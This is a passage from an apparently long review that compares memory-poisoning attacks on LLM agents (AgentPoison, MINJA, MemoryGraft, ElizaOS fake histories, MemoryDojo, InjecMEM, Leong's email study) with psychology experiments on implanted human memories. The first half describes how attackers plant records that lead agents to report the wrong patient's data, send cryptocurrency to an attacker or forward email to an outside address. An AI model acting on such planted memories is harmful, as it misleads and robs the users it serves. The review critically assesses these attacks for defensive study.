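where $s_i$ stands for the steps the agent recorded for request $q_i$. The three agents they tested retrieve between three and five records. Some agents add every new pair to their memory store, and others add only the tasks that went well.

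A false record in such a store is the closest machine counterpart of a false autobiographical memory, whether or not an agent can remember its own past, because it describes something the agent supposedly did, including the steps and their results. The agent also has no reason to check where the record came from, because the store is supposed to contain only records of its own work.

### AgentPoison

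*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the first attack of this kind, assumed a powerful attacker who could write a few records directly into the store. Each record paired a harmful action with a request containing a trigger, a short phrase chosen so that any request containing it would be close to the planted records in the embedding space and far from ordinary requests. When a request didn't contain the phrase, the agent retrieved ordinary records, and its accuracy on such requests fell by less than one percentage point on average.

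Chen and colleagues planted 20 records among a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and 2 in the memory of EHRAgent. EHRAgent normally starts with four records, but almost every attack they tried worked on a store that small, so they added 700 records of successful tasks to make the test harder.

The abstract gives an average success rate of over 80%. This matches the retrieval rate, which is the 81.2% of tests in which every record the agent retrieved was planted. When retrieval succeeded, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The final harm, such as a collision for the driving agent, occurred in 62.6% of all tests.

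If all the harm came from agents copying the planted action, that last figure should equal the product of the first two rates, which is only about half. Some of the harm may be ordinary error. When the question-answering agent ran on Llama 3, it answered about half of the questions wrongly with no attack. A rival attack with a retrieval rate of only 37% still scored 64% for final harm on the same agent. The 59.4% is therefore better evidence than the final harm figure that agents imitate planted records.

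### MINJA and the shared store

Few attackers can write to an agent's memory store or insert a trigger into another person's request. Dong and colleagues designed an attack, MINJA, that requires neither. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the answers. Dong and colleagues assume that the agent keeps all its users' tasks in one shared store.

The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data is now filed under patient B. The agent accepts the claim, looks up patient B and saves a record of the task. The attacker then repeats the question, including less of the claim each time. The agent retrieves its earlier records as examples, so it keeps switching to patient B even when the claim is gone. The final record contains an ordinary question about patient A and reasoning that switches to patient B. If a doctor later asks about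 patient A, the agent may retrieve that record, make the same switch and report the wrong patient's data.

Other versions of the attack replaced one drug or product with another. In a multiple-choice test, the agent learned to give the wrong letter whenever a certain word appeared. Dong and colleagues ran nine such substitutions for each row of the table. The last column gives the share of later requests in which the planted records misled the agent, which required the agent to both retrieve the records and use them.

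| Agent and data | Model | Records stored | Later requests misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III hospital records | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU hospital records | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

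The averages are 98.2% and 76.8%. Summaries of MINJA often give its effectiveness as "over 70%", which is true of the overall average but only three of the six rows. RAP saves a task only if the user is satisfied with the result. This does not hinder the attack, because the attacker is that user.

A MINJA record is an unusual kind of false memory because the agent did carry out the task as recorded, and only the claim it relied on was false. The record is like a person's accurate memory of a mistake they were tricked into making. The harm comes from the agent treating its recorded decision as a good precedent.

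The most important assumption is that users share one memory store. This is realistic for an agent that serves a whole hospital or company and learns from everyone's requests, but not for a personal assistant that keeps a separate memory for each user. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of sharing, but that setting allows people's data to be used for training and does not put one user's memories into another user's chats. They add that an attacker could get around separate stores by taking over the victim's account, which is much harder than sending a few questions.

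### What happens when the store holds genuine records

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) that MINJA's rates came from idealised conditions. They said an agent in regular use would have built up many correct records that would compete with the planted ones. They tested this on a health-record agent with a shared store, using one pair of patients and 50 differently worded attacks.

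| Store before the attack | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Four of the six genuine records were general health questions, and the other two were correctly answered questions about the victim. Those two probably mattered most, because with GPT-4o mini the agent usually retrieved them ahead of the planted records, whose wording was less similar to the new question. Sending four attack requests instead of two made no real difference, but retrieving more records brought the planted ones back into the context, as the last two rows show for four attack requests.

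The bottom row also suggests that correct examples help after retrieval. The store held six genuine records and four planted ones, so if each run started afresh, the agent would have had all ten in its context. GPT-4o mini still followed the planted records less often than when it had only planted records to imitate.

Dong and colleagues ran a test relevant to the objection, mixing the attack with between 25 and 100 ordinary requests from other users. On MIMIC-III, the share of later requests on which the agent was misled fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary requests rose. On eICU it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and on the shopping site it hardly changed. They suggest that the planted record stands out less on MIMIC-III because the questions there are short and look alike from one patient to the next.

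However, none of those ordinary requests mentioned the victim. Dong and colleagues therefore tested the effect of adding unrelated records, while Sunil and colleagues included correct records about the same patient. Together, the experiments suggest that the number of records in a store matters less than whether it already has a good example for the request. If so, a patient nobody has asked about yet would be an easier target than one with a long history of correct answers.

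Sunil and colleagues' attack was also much weaker than the original. They sent two or four messages, while Dong and colleagues used 15 attack questions for each patient and repeated each one in several shorter versions. Sunil and colleagues searched for similar records by counting the single-character edits between two texts, whereas Dong and colleagues compared embeddings. The number of runs behind each figure is also unclear, since neither 6.67% nor 27.27% of 50 attempts is a whole number.

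The objection is still fair, because MINJA's shopping and question-answering agents started with empty memory stores and EHRAgent started with four records. Sunil and colleagues predict that the attack would be very difficult in a hospital system with millions of records, but they tested a store of six. EHRAgent retrieved AgentPoison's planted records in at least 96% of tests on a store of 700, though that attacker had a trigger and direct access to the store.

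### MemoryGraft and planted successes

MINJA's attacker has to share a memory store with the victim. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, December 2025) describes an attack that gets in through a document instead. The agent, MetaGPT's DataInterpreter running on GPT-4o, analyses data by writing and running code. The attacker supplies a file that looks like ordinary project documentation but contains a block of code. When the agent reads the file, it runs the code, which creates a store of fake past successes.

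The store had 110 records, of which 100 described sound ways of cleaning data, training models and writing reports. The other ten recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks or uploading data to an outside server, and carried labels such as "validated" and "safe". The attack needed no trigger, because the planted records resembled common tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same dependence on resemblance with entries about the user.

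Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests and counted the planted records among those it retrieved:

$$\frac{\text{planted records retrieved}}{\text{all records retrieved}} = \frac{23}{48} \approx 48\%$$

Planted records made up 9% of the store, but the agent retrieved them about five times as often as it would have by picking records at random. The agent searched both by shared words and by similar meaning and combined the results, so each planted record had two chances to be retrieved.

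Srivastava and He write in the abstract that the agent "adopts the embedded unsafe patterns", but they report measurements only of retrieval. Copying is plausible, given what AgentPoison and MINJA found, but they give no rate for it. They also wrote the good records, the bad records and the 12 requests themselves, and several requests covered the same subjects as the bad records. A store of the agent's real work could produce a very different share.

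To reach memory, the attack also relies on the strong assumption that the agent will run any code it finds in a document. Such an agent is already seriously vulnerable, and an attacker could use the same opening to steal data immediately. As with the devinism skill for OpenClaw, the agent did not decide what to store. Srivastava and He acknowledge that their attacker knows which files the agent will read, and they describe the setting as close to one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system.

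However, this attack is closer to a false memory than MINJA is, because the records describe a series of successes in work that the agent never did.

### Invented histories and plans

Cryptocurrency agents are an attractive target because nobody can reverse a completed transfer. In the Princeton-led study *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) examined ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that trade and post on social media. They report that bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total. ElizaOS kept the conversation history for all users and platforms in one database.

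In one demonstration, an attacker sent the agent a Discord message containing an invented exchange, formatted like the agent's own history, and ending with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a different user on X later asked it to transfer cryptocurrency, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. The researchers did this on a test network, so no real funds moved. They got the same result by directly changing another agent's database.

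A true record could also help the attacker. Patlan and colleagues instructed the agent to treat replies on X as untrusted, which stopped a simple request for money. But after the owner made a genuine transfer through another channel, no defence of this type stopped a malicious transfer request on X. They attribute this to the new request looking consistent with what the agent had done before.

The researchers built a benchmark with more than 150 tasks and 500 attacks, and ran the multi-step tasks on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They put the same malicious text either in the results of a tool the agent used or in a summary of the agent's "past plans and actions". Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never followed the text when it came from a tool, but attacks through memory succeeded in 55.1% of cases on the most advanced reasoning model tested.

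The text from the tool even came with a more persuasive introduction. Patlan and colleagues conclude that models trust their own history. The benchmark cannot fully establish this, because it put the false history next to the user's request, and a model may give more weight to any text there. It also put the history straight into the context, so the 55.1% measures how often models used the false record once it was there, not how often an attacker could get it stored and retrieved.

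*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) extends the work to agents that operate websites. These agents store a plan for the current task and consult it as they go. The attacker changes the stored plan or history but not the user's instruction. The changes could introduce false reasoning, insert advertising, leak private data or replace the goal. A false plan, unlike a false task record, misrepresents what the agent had decided to do, so the agent carries on with a step it never chose.

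The paper describes its attacker as having minimal access because they can alter only the stored context. In practice, though, few outsiders can edit an agent's stored plan directly. The paper uses direct editing to imitate the result of other attacks, including indirect ones. This is a reasonable way to study how agents use corrupted memory, but it does not show how an attacker would corrupt that memory in the first place.

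### What access the attacker needs

| Access | Study | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Direct writing to the store, plus a trigger in the later request | Chen and colleagues | Planted action copied in 59% of cases after retrieval |
| Direct writing to stored history or plans | Patlan and colleagues, benchmark | False history followed in 55% of cases by the most advanced reasoning model |
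| An ordinary account on a shared store | Dong and colleagues | 57–99% of later requests misled |
| An ordinary account on a shared store | Sunil and colleagues | 0–38% success with six genuine records, 53–62% with none |
| A message to an agent with shared history | Patlan and colleagues, ElizaOS | A successful demonstration, no rate |
| A document whose code the agent runs | Srivastava and He | 48% of retrieved records were planted |

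The rates in the table measure different steps of the attack, so they can't be ranked against each other. The best evidence for a complete attack on task records comes from shared stores, where Dong and colleagues measured both the writing of false records and their later effect. The studies with direct access show that agents often imitate a false record once they have it. When the attacker controls only a document, there is much less evidence about task records than about notes on the user. Several groups have measured attacks on those notes from the document or email through to the later session.

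Later work has reduced what the attacker needs. *InjecMEM* (2026) presents an attack that needs only one interaction with the agent, while MINJA needs many. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark, the attacker controls only what a tool returns during one task, such as the text of a document or message, and cannot change the user's request, the memory system or any later tool result. But the tool's output becomes part of the agent's record of the task, and a memory system that learns from these records can store the attacker's text along with the agent's own steps.

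## What memory systems do to a planted entry over time

Most of the experiments described so far checked a planted entry once, in a session soon after the attack. In real use, the system adds entries to the memory store after each session and may rewrite or link old ones. Human memories can change when people recall them, but in the software tested here, an entry's text changes only when the system writes to the store. This section therefore examines how later writes affect a planted entry.

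### Following one entry through many sessions

Researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft designed *MemoryDojo* to answer this. It contains 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 tasks that an agent carries out in separate sessions with one shared memory. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from one of these domains. Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 also mix them but start with a memory that already holds about 48 ordinary conversations.

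The attacker's text appears once per run, at the end of a single tool result, normally in the first task. It is meant to make the agent do something in later tasks, such as transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend the Riverside View Hotel. After each session, the memory system receives a record of the user's request, the agent's messages and the tool results. The researchers left retrieved memories out of this record so that old entries would not be copied into every new one.

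A language model then looks for the attacker's content in the store and sorts what it finds into three classes. Suppose the attacker's text told the agent to recommend the Riverside View for every trip. An **exact** entry contains that text word for word. A **transformed** entry keeps the meaning in other words, such as "the user wants the Riverside View suggested whenever they travel". A **fragmented** entry keeps only part of it, perhaps just that the user is interested in the hotel. The published storage rates combine the three classes, so they do not show how often a system changed the wording. They may also include fragments too vague to influence anything.

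The researchers call it **persistence** when a later session retrieves the original entry. In one run, after the first session, the memory system Letta stored an instruction to send an email. Before the twentieth session, Letta again placed the same block of text at the top of the memories it gave the agent.

**Propagation** happens when the system later copies the attacker's content into new entries or into existing harmless ones. In the hotel example, the agent might retrieve the original entry in session 4 and recommend the Riverside View for a weekend away. The system then stores a record of that recommendation, which the agent retrieves in session 9. The planted preference is now also part of a record of the agent's own past work, and that record would remain if the original entry were deleted.

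Each session that retrieves the attacker's content falls into one of three groups, whose shares add up to one:

$$PE + PR + PP = 1$$

$PE$ is the share of these sessions that retrieved only original entries, $PR$ the share that retrieved only later ones, and $PP$ the share that retrieved both.

### Differences between memory systems

The next table gives results for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, with all tasks in one domain. The first figure in each cell is for a plain version of the attacker's text, and the second is for a version that another model refined for that memory system. The retrieval figures cover all later sessions, including sessions in runs where the system stored nothing.

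| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Share of those with later copies ($PR + PP$) | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99%, 98% | 90%, 93% | 40%, 63% | 21%, 44% | 46%, 71% |
| Graphiti | 98%, 100% | 33%, 31% | 18%, 37% | 8%, 9% | 25%, 30% |
| Letta | 99%, 96% | 65%, 72% | 23%, 54% | 15%, 46% | 17%, 51% |
| Mem0 | 61%, 77% | 57%, 72% | 22%, 46% | 8%, 21% | 15%, 40% |
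| Memora | 98%, 99% | 86%, 93% | 38%, 52% | 20%, 30% | 39%, 67% |

Four of the systems stored the planted content almost every time, so most of the differences between them arose after storage. Graphiti keeps the full text of each session but gives the agent only short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run, the attacker's text was stored word for word, but none of the facts Graphiti returned mentioned it. Memora extracts facts but can also return the original sessions linked to them, so a search that finds a harmless fact may also return the attacker's text.

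Mem0 loses much of the content at the first step, when its model selects which facts to extract. But it seems to retrieve stored content in more than nine out of ten later sessions, judging by the ratio of the two rates.

Letta keeps a small core memory that it supplies in every session, whatever the user asks. This probably explains why the plain text affected few of Letta's runs but affected most of the later tasks in those runs. A-MEM's failures were spread over more runs.

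With the refined text, the share of retrievals that included later copies rose by an average of 22 percentage points. The researchers suggest that several entries with the same message may look like an established rule. This is plausible, but obeying the attacker also produces copies, because the agent records what it did. An experiment that deleted the copies as they appeared could separate the two effects.

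What happens to a planted entry depends on the model as well as the memory system. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the planted content in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of tasks. With GPT-5.4 mini, Graphiti retrieved it in 38% of later sessions, and the agent acted on it in fewer than 1%.

### Competition from other entries

Planted entries generally lost influence as a trajectory went on. In trajectories that mixed domains, the share of tasks they affected fell from the first ten sessions after the attack to the sessions beyond the 30th for every system except Letta, where it stayed at about 15%. The entries also had much less effect outside the domain the attacker chose. With A-MEM, they influenced 22% of later tasks in that domain and 4% of those in other domains.

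Letta's result changed completely when the memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, memory empty at start | Later tasks affected, memory filled first | Runs affected, memory empty at start | Runs affected, memory filled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 47% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25% | 13% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
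| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32% | 22% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60% | 45% |

Letta still stored the attacker's content in 96% of these runs but retrieved it in only 8% of later sessions. The researchers think the existing memories affected what Letta moved into its core memory. Letta would have ranked as the most vulnerable system by tasks affected in a test that began with an empty store, but as the safest in a test with a full one. This supports Sunil and colleagues' objection to MINJA, that genuine records compete with planted ones. But competition did not protect Memora's users very well, since the attack still worked at least once in 45% of runs.

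*InjecMEM* measures how retrieval of a single planted entry declines. The attacker sends the agent one message, and the memory system stores the whole exchange. The main tests used MemoryOS, which holds recent exchanges in a queue and groups older ones by topic. The researchers filled the store with conversations on 19 subjects, planted the entry, and kept adding conversations while asking questions about the subject the attacker chose.

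On finance, MemoryOS retrieved the planted entry for 52% of first questions, 45% of the first ten and 30% of the first fifty. The last figure includes the early questions, so the rate for questions 11 to 50 was about 26%. MemoryOS retrieved an ordinary paragraph about finance just as often at first, but the rate fell to 6% over fifty questions. It kept retrieving the planted entry more often because that entry matched a wider range of finance questions.

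All the conversations added after the attack were on other subjects. A user who kept discussing finance would create more competing entries, and the planted one might disappear from the results sooner.

Across all subjects, the agent using MemoryOS gave the attacker's chosen answer in 36% of cases overall, and in 77% of cases where MemoryOS retrieved the planted entry. With MemGPT, another memory system, the overall rate was 18%. These figures come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model whose weights the attacker could inspect.

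Both systems keep the original text of conversations, and the attack depends on an exact string of words. A system that rewrites conversations before storing them might stop the attack, but the researchers left that case to future work. The attacker's text in *MemoryDojo* is a readable instruction, which can still work when reworded.

### Storing an instruction and acting on it

Even with the refined text, agents in *MemoryDojo* acted on the content in fewer than half of the sessions that retrieved it, except with Letta. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) studied this gap in 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that a model may store an instruction without later acting on it.

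Each run had four sessions. In the first, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules in a document store and save them. One document was a fake official memo requiring the agent to forward all outgoing email to an outside auditor, whose address belonged to the attacker. The next two sessions were ordinary work. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email. Leong ran this 40 times for each of four models and 10 times for each of the others. Leong checked whether the stored text included the attacker's address and whether the agent sent an email there.

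| Runs in which memory named the address | Runs with an email to the attacker | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90–100% | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, o3, o3-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| All | 30–60% | GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Pro, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| All | 10% | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| 93% | 20% | GPT-5.5 |
| 78–100% | None | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
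| 10% | 10% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 10–40%, always inside a security warning | None | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| None | None | GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 5 |

The storage rates are high partly because the user had asked the agent to save rules. With Opus 5, a content filter ended the session before the model could save or reject anything. The margin of error is also wide with ten runs, so a model that leaked in none of them could still have a true leak rate of up to 28%.

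Leong found that the planted entry had stayed dormant in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5 because the earlier task gave them no occasion to use it, not because they remembered the rule and declined to follow it. The user had asked only for a draft and given no news to put in it, and these models almost never sent any email. When the user supplied three project updates and asked the agent to send the message, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 20.

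For the last two models, the outcome seems to have depended on the memory's wording. They forwarded email in 11 of the 17 runs in which the memory contained a plain order to do so, and in none of the 23 in which it included a request for verification or a warning, or omitted the address. A change made while storing an entry may therefore make it harmless. Leong treats the result as an association, because a model that happens to be more cautious in a given run might both write a careful note and act carefully later.

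A software error provided firmer evidence that the stored text drives the behaviour. In the first round of tests, the memory tool saved only a label instead of the attacker's rule. Leong fixed the error, discarded the old results and repeated the test on all 29 models. GPT-5.1 emailed the attacker in 10 of 10 runs with the corrected tool, and in none of 10 when Leong restored the error on the same day.

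Leong also ran the attack on nine open models, which stored the rule in every run. In 1,480 of 2,520 runs, the agent searched the document store again during the ordinary sessions and so could see the memo a second time. When Leong removed the tool for reading stored facts, three other models, from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI, rebuilt the rule from the documents and emailed the attacker in 33% to 98% of runs. Deleting a planted entry may do little if the agent can still reach the document it came from.

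### Effects that appear late

Hadis Karimipour and a colleague at the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated trajectories to see when attacks on memory become visible. The colleague describes the study for general readers in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. The two researchers studied four kinds of attack, which they call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Some agents behaved almost normally for much of the interaction. Evaluations that checked one step at a time could miss slow drift and backdoor triggering until the effects appeared in later interactions.

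Leong's follow-up is a concrete case of such a delay, since GPT-5.4 seemed harmless until a user asked it to send something.

*MemoryDojo* provides figures on what an early check would miss. With the refined text and the Letta memory system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 26% of the sessions in which it first read the text and in 46% of later tasks. The later rate was also higher for the other four memory systems. With the plain text, the immediate rate was higher for all five, so memory attacks do not always work better later.

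### Products with undisclosed designs

The five systems in *MemoryDojo* are open source, so the researchers could compare the store before and after each session. Outsiders cannot do this with ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published enough detail about ChatGPT's dreaming process to show whether an odd sentence from an old conversation would be kept, merged with other facts or dropped. Because the summary shown to users is incomplete, an entry missing from it may still be stored.

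A product could follow any of the patterns above. If it always loads a core profile, an entry that reaches the profile might last as it did in Letta's runs with an empty memory. A user of such a product who has years of history might be as well protected as in Letta's runs with a full memory. A product that returns only brief facts might resemble Graphiti, unless it also looks up the original chats, as Memora does.

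Outside researchers could plant a harmless preference in a test account, use the account normally for several months and ask a related question every week. This would show how long the preference affected the answers, but it would not distinguish persistence from propagation, and a change to the product during the test could invalidate the result. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested the companies' own websites, they checked only whether the products stored the intended memory, not how long it lasted.

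## Experiments on false memories in people

Researchers can read a planted entry in an agent's memory files, but they can't inspect a person's memory directly. Psychologists know what they told a participant and what the participant later reports. They have to infer whether a wrong report comes from a changed memory, a guess or a wish to be helpful, and most disputes in this field are about that inference.

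### Misleading details and missing words

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students gave higher speeds when the question used the verb "smashed" than when it used "hit" or "contacted". In the second experiment, the researchers asked 50 students the question with "smashed" and 50 with "hit", and did not ask another 50 about speed (see also Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)*). A week later, the researchers asked all 150 students whether they had seen broken glass, which the film had not shown. Sixteen students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group not asked about speed.

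Changing one word in the question more than doubled the errors, though two thirds of the "smashed" group still answered correctly. The students' memory of the film may not have changed, because a student who concluded from the question that the crash was violent may have assumed that glass broke.

Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns (1978) tested whether people could still recognise what they had seen after reading a misleading question about it. Some participants watched slides in which a red car stopped at a stop sign, while others saw it stop at a yield sign. A later question named the sign correctly for some participants and wrongly for others. The participants then picked the original slide from a pair. Of those who had read the correct question, 75% chose the right slide, compared with 41% of those who had read the misleading one. Guessing would have produced 50%. The misleading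 information reduced accuracy more when it came after a delay, shortly before the test, than when it came straight after the slides.

The standard demonstration of the misinformation effect does not prove that the misleading question erased the original detail from memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza (1985) argued that many people never notice the detail or soon forget it, and that the misleading question gives them an answer to report. They changed the final test so that participants chose between the original detail and a new one that nobody had mentioned. People who had received misinformation then did about as well as people who had not. A person who reports the wrong detail may therefore still remember the correct one, or may have never noticed it or already forgotten it.

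The word-list test that researchers later gave to GPT-4.1 produces false memories in people without anyone telling them anything false. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995) developed this version of the test. In their second experiment, 30 students heard lists of 15 words, each related to a word that was not on the list. The students wrote down the missing word after 55% of the lists. In a later recognition test on those lists, they accepted 81% of the missing words as words they had heard, compared with 79% of the words they had in fact heard. In most cases they said they remembered hearing the missing word, though they could have said they only knew it had been on the list.

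The review *False memories in forensic psychology* points out that making people believe they saw a false detail is very different from making them believe they lived through a whole false episode. The court cases that made this research famous were about whole episodes.

### Getting lost in a shopping mall

In the 1990s, clinicians and memory researchers argued over memories of childhood abuse that adults had recovered, often during therapy. Some researchers suspected that therapists were unintentionally creating such memories. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published an experiment that tested whether suggestion could produce a memory of an entire event.

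*Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes the procedure. A parent or adult sibling of each of the 24 participants supplied true stories from the participant's childhood and confirmed that the participant had not got lost in a mall at around the age of five. Each participant then received a booklet with three true stories and a false one. In the false story, the participant got lost in a mall or department store for a long time, an elderly woman found them crying, and they returned to their family. The researchers tailored this story to each participant with details from the relative, such as where the family used to shop. Participants wrote down what they remembered of each event, or that they did not remember it. Two interviews followed, one to two weeks apart.

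By the end of the study, six participants (25%) reported a full or partial memory of the false event. Participants remembered 68% of the true events. Loftus and Pickrell presented the result as proof that such memories are possible and did not claim to know how common they are. Critics objected that the sample was small and that the study did not define a "full" or "partial" memory.

Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 participants and registered their analysis plan in advance. They excluded another 63 people because a relative thought the person might really have got lost in a shopping centre. They told participants the study was about why people remember some childhood events and not others. Each of the two video interviews lasted 20 to 30 minutes. Interviewers kept asking for details, suggested that the memory might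 come back, and encouraged participants to imagine or speculate if they could not recall the event.

Two coders read each account, and a third settled any disagreement. They coded a memory as full if the person substantially remembered the event, and as partial if the account showed at least some element of remembering. One participant recalled only that the elderly lady was nice and that it was a relief to see her mother again, which counted as partial. Another only speculated that she would have been very upset, which did not count as a memory.

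The coders found a full or partial false memory in 15% of participants after the booklet, 19% after the first interview and 35% after the second. At the end of the second interview, before revealing the deception, the interviewers asked participants whether they remembered the event and, if not, whether they believed it had happened.

| How participants stood at the end | Share of the 123 |
|---|---|
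| Full memory, according to coders | 8% |
| Partial memory, according to coders | 27% |
| Remembered the event, by their own account | 14% |
| Did not remember it but believed it had happened | 52% |

The replication confirms the original finding, with the reported 35% at the very top of the range (15–35%) that Murphy and colleagues had said in advance they would accept as a success. It also shows how much the figure depends on who decides. Most of the people whom the coders credited with a memory did not claim one themselves. The coders did not always agree with each other either. Researchers measure such agreement with a statistic called kappa,

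$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The coders reached 0.60 with each other, and their verdicts reached 0.46 with the participants' own.

Murphy and colleagues also report that, of the 105 participants with no memory of the event at the booklet stage, nine said at the end that they remembered it. Another eight had already described a memory in the booklet. Those memories may also be false, since the participants wrote them down after reading the false story, but some of these participants may really have got lost without the relative knowing. Three participants described a memory from the start and still insisted it was real after learning that the researchers had invented the story. Without those three, the coders'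 rate would be 33%.

The false memories were weaker than the true ones. Participants whom the coders judged to have a false memory rated its clarity at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for true events. Those who said they remembered the false event rated their willingness to testify about it in court at 5.3 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for true events. When the interviewer revealed that one of the four stories was false, 85% of all participants correctly picked the mall story. They may not have doubted it before then, because they now knew that one story was false, and their families often talked about many of the true events.

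Murphy and colleagues also showed 1,006 members of the public short extracts from the interviews. These mock jurors thought the speaker remembered the false event in 39% of cases, slightly more often than the coders did. When the speaker claimed to remember the event, 70% of jurors believed it had happened, but 58% believed it even when the speaker neither remembered the event nor believed in it. The jurors may have been responding less to the quality of the memory than to the interviewer, who presented the event as fact in the published extract.

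Getting lost is common in childhood, and a parent may forget it. Other studies used events that a family would be less likely to forget. Drouin and colleagues list several such studies, all with students. In one, researchers told 51 students that they had caused or witnessed an accident in public, such as knocking a punch bowl over the bride's parents at a wedding. None remembered the event in the first interview, but about 25% did in the third. In another, researchers pasted childhood photographs of 20 students into a picture of a hot-air balloon ride, and after three interviews half had a clear or partial memory of the ride.

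### Remembering a crime or accepting that it happened

Research teams used different criteria to distinguish remembering an event from accepting that it took place. Alan Scoboria and colleagues (2017) tried to address this by rescoring 423 reports from eight implantation studies with a single scheme. Their judges assessed how far each participant accepted the suggestion, how much the participant added to it, and whether the account contained mental images. They did not count a report as a memory if the participant said at the end that they had no memory of the event, however detailed the account was.

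Under this scheme, about 22% of participants had a full or "robust" false memory and about 9% had a partial one. Another 23% accepted the event to some degree without remembering it. Quoted rates of 22%, 30% and "more than half" may therefore all come from the same data.

*Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* (Shaw and Porter, 2015) had reported a far higher figure two years earlier. Shaw and Porter told 30 Canadian students that they had committed an assault, an assault with a weapon or a theft between the ages of 11 and 14, and that the police had become involved. They told another 30 that they had been injured, been attacked by a dog or lost a large sum of money. The students' caregivers had described a true emotional event and reported no police contact.

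Each student had three interviews of about 40 minutes, roughly a week apart. The interviewer always began with the true event to gain credibility, then introduced the false one, adding the name of a real friend from that time and the city where the student had lived. Nobody remembered the false event at first. The interviewer told students that most people can retrieve lost memories if they try hard enough, guided them through imagining the scene, and asked them to picture it every night at home. She left long silences, which students often filled with further details. If students asked whether a detail was right, she said it sounded like what their parents had described.

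Shaw and Porter set six conditions for a false memory. The student had to

- report details of the event in the last interview,
- include the false information about where it happened and who was there,
- give an account with at least ten details of their own,
- have had no memory of the event when the interviewer first mentioned it,
- not have discussed the questionnaire with their caregivers, and
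- say after the debriefing that they had believed the event happened and that they had forgotten it.

By this standard, 21 of the 30 students in the crime group (70%) had a false memory of a crime, and 23 of the other 30 had a false memory of the non-criminal event. Shaw and Porter called the definition very conservative, but its last condition is about belief, and a student could meet the others by working out how the event might have gone and telling it as a story. They acknowledge that they did not separate false memories from false beliefs. The students' confidence ratings are also a reason to doubt that these were all memories. Students with false memories of a crime described them in about 72 details on average, but rated their confidence in them at 2.9 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for their true memories.

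Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2017), in *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, had two trained judges rescore the same transcripts. With Shaw and Porter's rules, the judges also arrived at 70%. They found a false memory of a crime in only eight of the 30 students (26%) with the rules from Scoboria's pooled analysis, and in nine (30%) with rules from an older study. In both cases, another 43% had accepted the event or described images of it without seeming to remember it. Both sets of rules therefore moved more than half of the original "memories" into a weaker category.

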